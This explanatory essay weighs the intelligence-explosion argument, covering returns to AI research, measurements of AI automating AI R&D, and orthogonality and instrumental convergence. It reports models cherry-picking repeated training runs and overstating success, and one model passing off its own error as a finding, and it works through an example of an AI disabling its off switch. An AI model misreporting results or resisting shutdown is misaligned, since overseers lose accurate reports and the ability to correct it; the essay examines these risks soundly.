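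In smooth equations of this kind, few formulas give growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. Ord's second result makes this middle range much larger. AI doesn't improve smoothly, because each round of self-improvement takes time. Ord calls the time from one AI to its successor the generation time.

If every generation takes a year, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time (a singularity), however large the improvements are. Even if capability squared with each generation, going from 2 to 4 to 16 to 256, only finitely many generations would fit before any given date, and each would add a finite amount. A singularity would require infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero.

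Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a quarter, and so on. The total never exceeds two years, so infinitely many generations fit into that time. Capability would then reach infinity at the end of the second year, even if each generation added only a fixed amount. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a similar case in 1985. If computing speed doubled in two years, and the faster machines then did the research for the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on, computing speed would reach infinity after four years.

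The generation time also has to shrink fast enough. If generations took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time would grow without limit, and the singularity would never arrive.

Now suppose that no generation can take less than an eighth of a year, or about six and a half weeks. The first four generations take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year as before, and every later one takes 1/8. Only five generations then fit into two years, instead of infinitely many. If each generation doubles capability, the AI is 32 times as capable after two years and improves 256-fold every year after that. The growth rate rises until the generation time reaches its floor, and from then on growth is exponential.

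Ord thinks each feedback loop in self-improvement probably has a minimum length, though AI might shorten them all a great deal. An AI can rewrite the program that runs it as an agent in seconds, but changing only that program soon stops helping. Designing a better pretraining method takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machinery can take decades.

Ord therefore expects progress to start at the exponential pace that human researchers set, accelerate as AI takes over the work, settle into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and finally level off near some limit. The danger would depend on how fast the machine-speed phase is and how long it lasts, and his theorem sets no useful limit on either. He notes that even if AI made research only ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would happen in a year.

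### Estimates of the return to research

Estimating the return means comparing research effort with the improvement it produced, but good records of both are rare. The best data in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* come from chess. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, studied Stockfish, a chess engine whose developers test proposed changes in public. It measured effort by the number of tests, and improvement by the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain in playing strength.

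Epoch AI estimated a return of 0.83 for chess software, with a standard error of 0.15. That is just below the threshold of 1, and the true value could be above it. Its middle estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software were all above 1, but each relied on a single average rate of improvement. Epoch AI gave the chess figure the most weight and called the evidence inconclusive. A 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found a much lower return, about 0.3, for the US economy as a whole.

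Other researchers have tried to estimate the return for AI itself. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that it could plausibly be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI had automated AI research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then estimated how dramatic the result would be. They reached their central value by adjusting an existing estimate step by step:

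- Epoch AI's figure for computer vision gives a return of about 1.4.
- More efficient training also allows developers to train more capable models, which doubles the figure to 2.8.
- Improvements after pretraining, such as further training and better prompts, raise it to 4.
- Computing power for experiments has been growing, but would stay fixed in their scenario. This lowers the figure to 3.
- Growing hardware has also given researchers fresh easy discoveries at each new scale. Without those, the figure is 1.7.
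- Returns will probably worsen by the time AI automates research, which leaves 1.2.

Davidson and Houlden put the return at a plausible 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60 percent chance that it is above 1. They acknowledge that this involves a lot of guesswork. Their starting figure is one of Epoch AI's estimates from a single rate of improvement, so neither study is independent confirmation of the other.

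Davidson and Houlden's forecast also depends on two other quantities. The first is how much faster software research would become when AI first replaced every human researcher at a company, with 30 equally able AIs per person, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that research would become 2 to 32 times faster. The second is how much room software has left to improve. Overall, they give about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years' worth would. They argue that a thirtyfold speed-up would need a radically new kind of progress.

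Three years of recent progress roughly took AI from GPT-2, which often couldn't keep a paragraph coherent, to the first version of ChatGPT. Since the AIs in this forecast begin as good as human researchers, another jump of that size could take them well beyond human ability in many fields. The forecast is still slower than some versions of the doom scenario. Nick Bostrom considered a transition of days or weeks plausible in *Superintelligence*, and Davidson and Houlden give only about a 20 percent chance to an explosion faster than the one *AI 2027* forecasts.

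In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), GovAI researcher Karthik Tadepalli objects to treating many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. He divides research into tasks, some of which only humans can do at first. Greater capability lets AI do more of these tasks, and greater efficiency lets the same computing power do more work on the tasks AI can already do.

A self-sustaining acceleration needs improvements in both capability and efficiency. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its share of the work almost instantly, and the human share then limits the pace. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more tasks, so each gets less. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The outcome depends on the lower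 of the two returns. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of his simulations.

That number mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast AI efficiency is improving, so it is not really a forecast of even odds. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

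*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the threshold using an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI ability. By its calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Its rough figure for the period since AI coding agents appeared is 9 percent. That figure has been rising, so the paper doesn't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

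Most of these results are close to the dividing line, a return of 1. Ord warns that small differences in the return near that line lead to completely different outcomes, while the measurements are rough. A return above 1 today might also fall later. The estimates are still enough to reject both Good's "unquestionably" and any confident claim that software progress can't accelerate by itself.

### Harder ideas and the limits of software

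The oldest objection to an intelligence explosion is that research gets harder as it goes on. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling at a regular rate took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. AI researchers have used up easy gains too. Tadepalli's examples are deleting duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

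This objection doesn't settle the matter, because β in the growth equation already represents it. Human research has kept going despite ideas getting harder to find because the number of researchers rose. In a software explosion, research itself would increase the number of researchers, so the outcome depends on whether the workforce grows fast enough to make up for the difficulty. Chip doublings arrived roughly on schedule for decades only because companies kept hiring people. The return measures whether AI could replace that hiring.

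The growing difficulty of finding new ideas is a more serious obstacle if the return keeps falling. Software can't improve forever, because hardware limits what any program can do. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much room for improvement remains by comparing AI with people. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 calculations during a lifetime of learning. They suppose that an AI able to automate AI research would need about 10^28 calculations to train, ten thousand times as many. Human learning is itself far from perfect, since people have short lives and spend much of them on other things.

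From this they guess that software could become between one million times and ten million billion times as efficient before it reached its limits, which is 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. The range is wide because so little is known about those limits, but even the low end leaves room for a large jump. They also assume that the return falls steadily as software approaches the limit. With their central values, progress speeds up at first and starts to slow well before software gets there.

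### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers spend much of their time running experiments, and a million AI researchers would need computing power for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing power and one third on people. If that split reflects how much each contributes, doubling the number of researchers while computing power stays fixed increases research output by only about 26 percent. The effective return is then a third of the measured return. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would put all their estimates of the return below 1, including those for language models.

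The bottleneck could be tighter than this. Their calculation assumes that extra researchers can always get a little more out of the same computers, by planning better experiments or running smaller ones. If each discovery needs a fixed amount of computing, extra researchers eventually add nothing, and the supply of chips limits progress whatever the value of λ divided by β.

Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller reduction for the same problem, from 4 to 3. They reason that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Companies have bought far more computing power in recent years, but their training runs have grown too. Progress was therefore fast even though the number of these experiments they could run didn't rise. Davidson and Houlden add that improvements made after pretraining need less computing power to test.

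This disagreement matters more than any other in the debate. If Davidson and Houlden had divided by three at that step, as Ho and Whitfill do, and changed nothing else, their central estimate would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2. Tadepalli's 49 percent doesn't help resolve it, because he deliberately leaves out the computing power that experiments and training need.

Davidson and Houlden's argument is reasonable but indirect, because they infer what would happen with fixed computing power from a period when computing power grew quickly. Epoch AI had noted that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, which may mean that software progress depends on hardware progress. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers, which would be more informative than another simulation.

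Computing power would grow rather than stay fixed. Companies were still building data centres rapidly in 2026, and AI might help to design better chips. Both would make acceleration easier, but they would also make it depend on building factories, power plants and data centres, which takes years and is visible to outsiders.

### Training takes time

Developers need months to pretrain a leading model, so as long as each improvement requires a new model, each generation takes at least that long. If a generation takes three months, compressing ten years of progress into one would require each of the year's four generations to deliver two and a half years' worth. At the recent pace, two and a half years of progress amounts to roughly a 300-fold increase in effective computing power, the combined effect of more hardware and better software.

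Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to finish training sooner rather than to make the next model stronger. They would then get more generations, each with a smaller improvement. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which AIs make this trade-off, and found that their main conclusion still held. Developers can also improve a finished model with further training or better tools, without starting again. Such changes are quick, but Ord expects them to yield less and less if the underlying model stays the same.

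*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model: once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly gains can build on each other. Training time is therefore a good argument against an explosion within days, like Sable's last leap from its own redesign to superintelligence, but a weak one against an explosion that lasts a year or two, as in *AI 2027*.

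The delays are worse for research that depends on the physical world. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk (2026) simulated agents that look for discoveries by choosing an idea and testing it. The more intelligent agents chose better, but their tests took just as long. An agent that always chose correctly finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, and in 902 when each test took a hundred times as long.

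Luuk also shows that the advantage of intelligence is bounded in this setting. If one agent knows the best idea a tenth of the time and guesses otherwise, a perfect agent can be at most ten times as fast. This bound follows from his assumption that intelligence affects only the choice of test, but a clever scientist may also invent a quicker test, or one that settles several questions at once. Luuk accepts that purely digital work avoids much of the limit, and AI research is mostly digital. His result is therefore a better objection to the later parts of the doom story, such as molecular factories, than to the feedback loop.

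Existing attempts at self-improvement are limited evidence about whether it could run away. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews systems that criticise and revise their own work, and concludes that most soon stop improving. Without an outside check, models often fail to recognise their own mistakes and can make a correct answer worse. But much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it mainly concerns single models working on their own answers. An AI company has an outside check, because it can train a model with a proposed improvement and measure the result.

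Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements, a problem that applies to companies too. A model could become an excellent programmer, for example, but remain poor at deciding which experiments are worth running. Each generation would then be more useful than the last, but the self-improvement loop would stay weak.

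### Chalmers and Thorstad

Philosophers have debated whether to believe the growth equation or anything like it. David Chalmers, known mainly for his work on consciousness, gave the fullest defence of Good's reasoning in his 2010 paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". He argued that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, followed by AI somewhat beyond human level and then by superintelligence. He expected each step to happen unless something prevented it, such as a disaster, a lack of resources or a decision to stop.

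The last step relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. He claimed that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, an AI that is 10 percent more capable than its designer can design a successor at least 10 percent more capable than itself. Repeating this eventually takes capability past any given level.

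Chalmers inferred that small gains in intelligence can produce large gains in design, partly from a comparison between people. Alan Turing and an average person differ little in ability on the scale of all possible minds, but Turing helped to invent the computer, while the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replied in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024). He disputed the claim that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until it is orders of magnitude beyond the average human's. He thinks this claim is extraordinary, so its supporters need unusually good evidence. A few examples of one improvement leading to another are not enough, because accelerating growth in technology has rarely lasted long.

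Thorstad gave several reasons to expect runaway growth to end early in AI as well: ideas get harder to find, research runs into bottlenecks, hardware is approaching physical limits, and intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess and several other fields, computing power has grown exponentially while performance has improved only linearly.

Chalmers's example about Turing concerns a single step within the human range, so it can't show that the same thing will happen at each of many later steps, after the easy discoveries are gone. Thorstad is right about this, and the proportionality thesis needs support from measurements like those Epoch AI and others have since attempted.

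Even if the thesis is true, improvement could be fast or slow. At 10 percent per generation, a thousandfold improvement takes 73 generations. That is 73 years if each takes a year and about six years if each takes a month. Chalmers's argument can therefore support the claim that superintelligence will come eventually without supporting the second premise, that it will come quickly.

Thorstad's argument about straight lines is weaker than it looks. Elo ratings, which measure chess players' strength, are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Ord points out that steady progress in Elo can therefore be described equally well as exponential progress in the odds of winning. Nobody has shown which scale is the natural one for intelligence. This also makes it hard to say what "orders of magnitude" beyond human intelligence would mean, so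 it is as much a problem for believers in the singularity as for Thorstad.

Thorstad rejects the claim of sustained acceleration and fairly demands evidence for it, which nobody had provided in 2026. But the doom scenario doesn't require sustained acceleration. An AI that already matches the best human researchers might become dangerous after gaining three years of progress in one. Davidson and Houlden think this smaller jump is more likely than not once AI can do all the work of AI research. Their forecast begins only at that point, so whether and when it applies depends on how much of that work AI can do now and how soon it could do the rest.

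## How much of AI development AI already does

By December 2026 AI could not yet do all the work of AI research, but it already did a large part of it. It is hard to tell how large, because people use "self-improvement" for three different things:

- AI speeds up human researchers, for example by writing their code.
- AI improves one component, such as a training program, after people have chosen the component and the measure of success.
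- AI designs and trains its own successor, with nobody directing it.

The self-improvement loop would be complete only if an AI built its successor alone, and no company has reported such an AI. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote of that stage in Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, "We are not there yet." In September, OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet know how to reach that stage safely (Fortune, 2026).

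### Who writes the code

The essay also contains the most detailed public figures on how an AI company uses its own models. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. The figure counts lines of code, so it doesn't measure who decided what the code should do.

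Anthropic also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

A post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, prompted a discussion of how large the real gain could be. Suppose an engineer spent half the day coding and half on other work, such as planning and testing ideas, and every project needs a fixed mix of the two. If coding then took no time, the engineer could finish twice as many projects and would write twice as much code. If every project still needs a fixed mix, code output could rise eightfold only if the other work had taken up no more than an eighth of the day.

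More likely, engineers now produce a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Anthropic reports, for example, that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but they did not save four years, because the company would not otherwise have done the work.

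Employees' estimates are lower than the code count. In an internal survey in March 2026, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams compared their output using the newest model with what they would produce without AI. Their median answer was a fourfold speed-up, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, on whether a model could automate research, for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The March survey had a larger sample, but people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up.

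Faster coding also created a bottleneck, because people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change as well. The company looked back at past failures of its website and found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them.

### Improving a component

AI has also improved parts of AI systems directly. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a program in which a language model proposes changes to an algorithm, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, and it found a faster way to do one calculation used in training them. This shortened Gemini's training by about 1 percent, so an AI did speed up the training of its successors, but only very slightly.

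The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia presented the same month, applies a similar search to itself. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own program, tests each new version on programming problems, and keeps the useful ones. Its score on a test made from real software bugs rose from 20 to 50 percent. Klainerman notes that such changes can also make the agent better at improving itself further. But the language model inside it stayed the same, so all the gains came from changes to the program around the model. Ord expects changes of that kind to stop yielding much.

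Anthropic runs a similar test on each new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training. Engineers have already optimised the code that trains its large models, so that code has much less room for improvement. Comparing the models with each other and with a person is more informative, because all of them started from the same code.

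In a larger experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety and let them choose the method. The problem was how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A method's score is the share it recovers of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80, for example, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap.

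Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with each other. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells. The experiment therefore shows that agents can search for a method with little help when they have a score to raise, but not that they can make discoveries that work outside the test.

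METR's measurements cover a wider range of tasks. Its staff time skilled people on a task and give the same task to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

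This doesn't mean that a model can take over any 27 hours of a researcher's job. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and well specified, so the times measure how long a newcomer would take, not someone who already knows the project. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work in which each step depends on the last. A project that required four such tasks to succeed in a row would succeed one time in sixteen, if the chances were independent.

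AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mostly on measures of programming and mathematics. Developers can score such work automatically in training, but they can't automatically score whether an experiment was worth running, and people still make most decisions about which experiments to run.

### Choosing what to try

Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgment using records of real work. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had gone in an unhelpful direction. It gave various models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model's idea was judged better 51 percent of the time in November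 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the result doesn't show that Claude now has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. With win rates of 64 and 20 percent, a model would match the researchers overall only if about two thirds of their decisions were bad. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence, because it compares models on the same moments.

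METR's newest tasks include some that need judgment, and models do worse on these than on coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI tested six models on some of its own work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing charts. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them met the standard for an employee on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first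 attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output higher than better work done by people.

GPT-6 Astra showed poor research judgment in an earlier round of the test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models instead of fixing the limit.

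The best average in that October round was 65 percent, so if the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in a few weeks. A model could reach the employee standard on some of these tasks soon. Epoch AI already lets AI make its basic charts. But Epoch AI does not build leading models, so its tasks are only a rough guide to the work at labs that do.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a closer test, in which each model had to carry out a whole research project and discover a better training technique by itself. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recently published technique in which an AI teaches itself from its own mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training data did not include the paper on that technique, each got 3,000 hours on AI chips and a strong existing method to improve on.

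Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the improvement in the human paper. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of it, apparently by copying older methods. Sol's version also slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent after accounting for that. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, whose results vary by chance, and reported the best results. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its final write-up. People therefore had to check every result, which offset some of the time saved.

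Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the paper in training, and gave Fable 5 the paper's text in a separate run. These models still fell short of the original result, so they had trouble making the idea work as well as coming up with it. The tests cover a single paper, and both companies have released stronger models since. They are still the best public evidence on whether AI can do AI research from start to finish, because nobody gave the models a method except in the separate Fable 5 run.

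OpenAI's internal figures are similarly uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises the results in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Without human help, agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on these agents, yet OpenAI wrote that "humans are still central to AI development".

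### How much faster the models improve

A company could write far more code without making its models improve any faster, so METR tried to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They compared the models' scores on an index combining many tests before and after October 2025.

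Since that month, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

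METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On the central estimate, that means AI made Anthropic's models improve roughly 1.7 times as fast as they otherwise would have. An eightfold rise in code, and a fourfold rise in employees' estimates of their own output, accompanied less than a twofold rise in the speed of progress. This gap is unsurprising, since progress also depends on computing power and on choosing good experiments.

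Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment, though METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to disclose the cuts.

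The estimate surprised some specialists. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects self-improving AI to go very badly, thinks progress is now several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The comparison is loose, because that scenario's multiplier covers only the discovery of better training methods, while METR's figure also reflects growth in computing power. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) took the findings as strong evidence that full automation is closer, but only moderate evidence that the gains would then compound.

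In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 carried a low risk of catastrophe. METR also found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### The case that nothing has closed the loop

In December 2025 Mohamed El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had observed sustained recursive self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper. That is still true if it means an AI building its successors alone. El Louadi also described current models as narrow, which is now outdated. A year later, models from one family wrote most of a company's code, ran experiments and measurably sped up its progress.

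Klainerman made a fuller case in October 2026, when much of this evidence was already public. He accepts that systems such as AlphaEvolve improve parts of the machinery they learn with, but denies that this comes close to a self-sustaining process. He compares the problem to making life in a laboratory. Chemists can make many of the parts of a cell, but nobody has made them work together as a living cell, and a reaction that works on its own may fail when other compounds are present.

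The comparison is a fair warning against adding up separate successes. The models in Owen and Bye's test could write code, run experiments and analyse results, but could not complete the project. But AI research can speed up before it can run without people. Unlike a half-finished cell, which does nothing, a half-automated laboratory already produces better models sooner, and it can automate one more task at a time.

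Klainerman's deeper objection is that AI may never produce new concepts. Today's systems get better at objectives people give them, such as predicting the next fragment of text or writing faster code. He asks what objective could have led a machine to discover calculus, evolution or quantum mechanics. In mathematics, he contrasts Niels Abel, who proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, with Évariste Galois, who explained why by studying the symmetries of the solutions. Galois's idea transformed algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof. Klainerman thinks AI may produce many proofs like Abel's without ever producing a theory like Galois's.

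Klainerman left open whether all the proofs that OpenAI had announced were correct. By the end of November AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so there is little doubt that it can solve some of the hardest problems. This doesn't refute his argument, because a hard proof need not contain a new concept. But the argument would also imply that people cannot form new concepts. Natural selection favored only survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who discovered calculus, so a process can lead to new concepts without having them as its objective. Klainerman would probably reject the parallel, since he doubts that physical processes fully explain the human mind.

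Favaro and Clark answer him differently. They note that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If they are right, AI could take over nearly all AI research without an idea like Galois's. But the technique in Owen and Bye's test was an ordinary advance of this kind, and the models did not find it. The evidence against full automation in 2026 therefore comes more from this failure in routine research than from the lack of great new concepts.

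If current trends continue, this may not last long. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. This assumes that models will get better at choosing experiments as steadily as they have got better at running them. The most useful trend for testing that assumption would be how often a model improves on a good researcher's good decisions, but Anthropic has published only one figure for this, about 20 percent.

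## Whether a very capable AI would pursue goals nobody chose

The third premise of the doom scenario is that a superintelligence would pursue goals its makers did not intend. Even rapid self-improvement would be much less frightening if the resulting AI pursued the goals people intended. Those who accept this premise argue that high intelligence doesn't guarantee decent goals, that many different goals would lead an AI to resist control, and that developers can't reliably choose an AI's goals.

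### Intelligence and final goals

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom (2012) stated it in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that it is possible for almost any level of intelligence to go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. If Bostrom is right, a machine could plan far better than any human and use all that ability to count the grains of sand on one island.

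Bostrom argued that such a clever machine could notice that this was pointless, or that harming people was wrong, without caring. He cited David Hume's view that beliefs never lead to action without some desire, but his thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if there are moral truths that move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might be unable to grasp them and still plan brilliantly. Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man's preference may be irrational, but it needn't make him bad at planning.

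In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. That doesn't show that anyone is likely to build one. As the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence*, an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have any other particular goal. The orthogonality thesis therefore removes one reason for optimism, but the case for pessimism needs other arguments.

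### Why a harmless goal could lead an AI to resist

Part of the concern that a very capable AI would pursue goals nobody chose comes from instrumental convergence. Bostrom argued that some means are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

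The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument four years earlier in *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), warning that an AI with harmless goals could still do harm. His example, which he explains in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries to switch it off.

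Suppose an AI's only goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as it can in a hundred days, and it calculates a million a day. Its owners plan to switch it off after the first day. If it does nothing but calculate, it will finish with one million decimals.

Now suppose it instead spends the first day trying to disable the switch, with a 50 percent chance of success. It gets 99 million decimals over the remaining 99 days if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so its expected total is 49.5 million. Resisting would still be the better choice with any chance of success above about 1 percent.

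This AI needs to stay switched on only because that lets it produce more decimals, not because it fears death or values existing. For the same reason, it would try to stop its owners from changing its goal and try to get more computers.

The result changes if the AI also has another goal. Suppose it counts disobeying its owners as a loss equal to 100 million decimals. Trying to disable the switch is then worth 49.5 million minus 100 million, so the AI does better by calculating until they switch it off. The result also requires a goal that extra time and resources would help achieve. Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, which gathering resources would delay.

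Bostrom argued that even a modest goal might not be safe. An AI whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recheck the count, because each check would make it slightly more certain. This argument too holds only if the AI places no value on whatever the checking uses up.

The pi example also assumes that the AI always picks the action with the highest expected total. Omohundro argued that capable systems would come to behave this way because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, spending money without ending up better off. He argued that a system able to improve itself would remove such flaws. Bostrom was more cautious, pointing out that an agent may lose little from its inconsistencies if nobody exploits them.

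### Objections to instrumental convergence

David Thorstad, who had earlier disputed the intelligence explosion, objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) that people move too easily from the claim that power would be useful to an agent to the claim that the agent would pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Gallow adds that something useful may not be worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and might not work.

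The doom scenario also requires an AI to pursue power far enough to take it from humanity permanently. Most people want some money and influence, but very few want to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because the prospect doesn't appeal to them. In the pi example, someone who predicts catastrophe has to show that the AI would give too little weight to everything besides decimals.

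Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis mathematically. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, so there is no general reason to expect her to choose survival over destruction, or more resources over fewer.

Gallow did find that Sia would lean towards actions with more predictable results, keeping her present desires, and actions that leave her more choices later. To illustrate the last of these, suppose one action leads to a single outcome and another lets Sia choose among nine. If she ranks all ten outcomes at random, her favourite will be among the nine 90 percent of the time.

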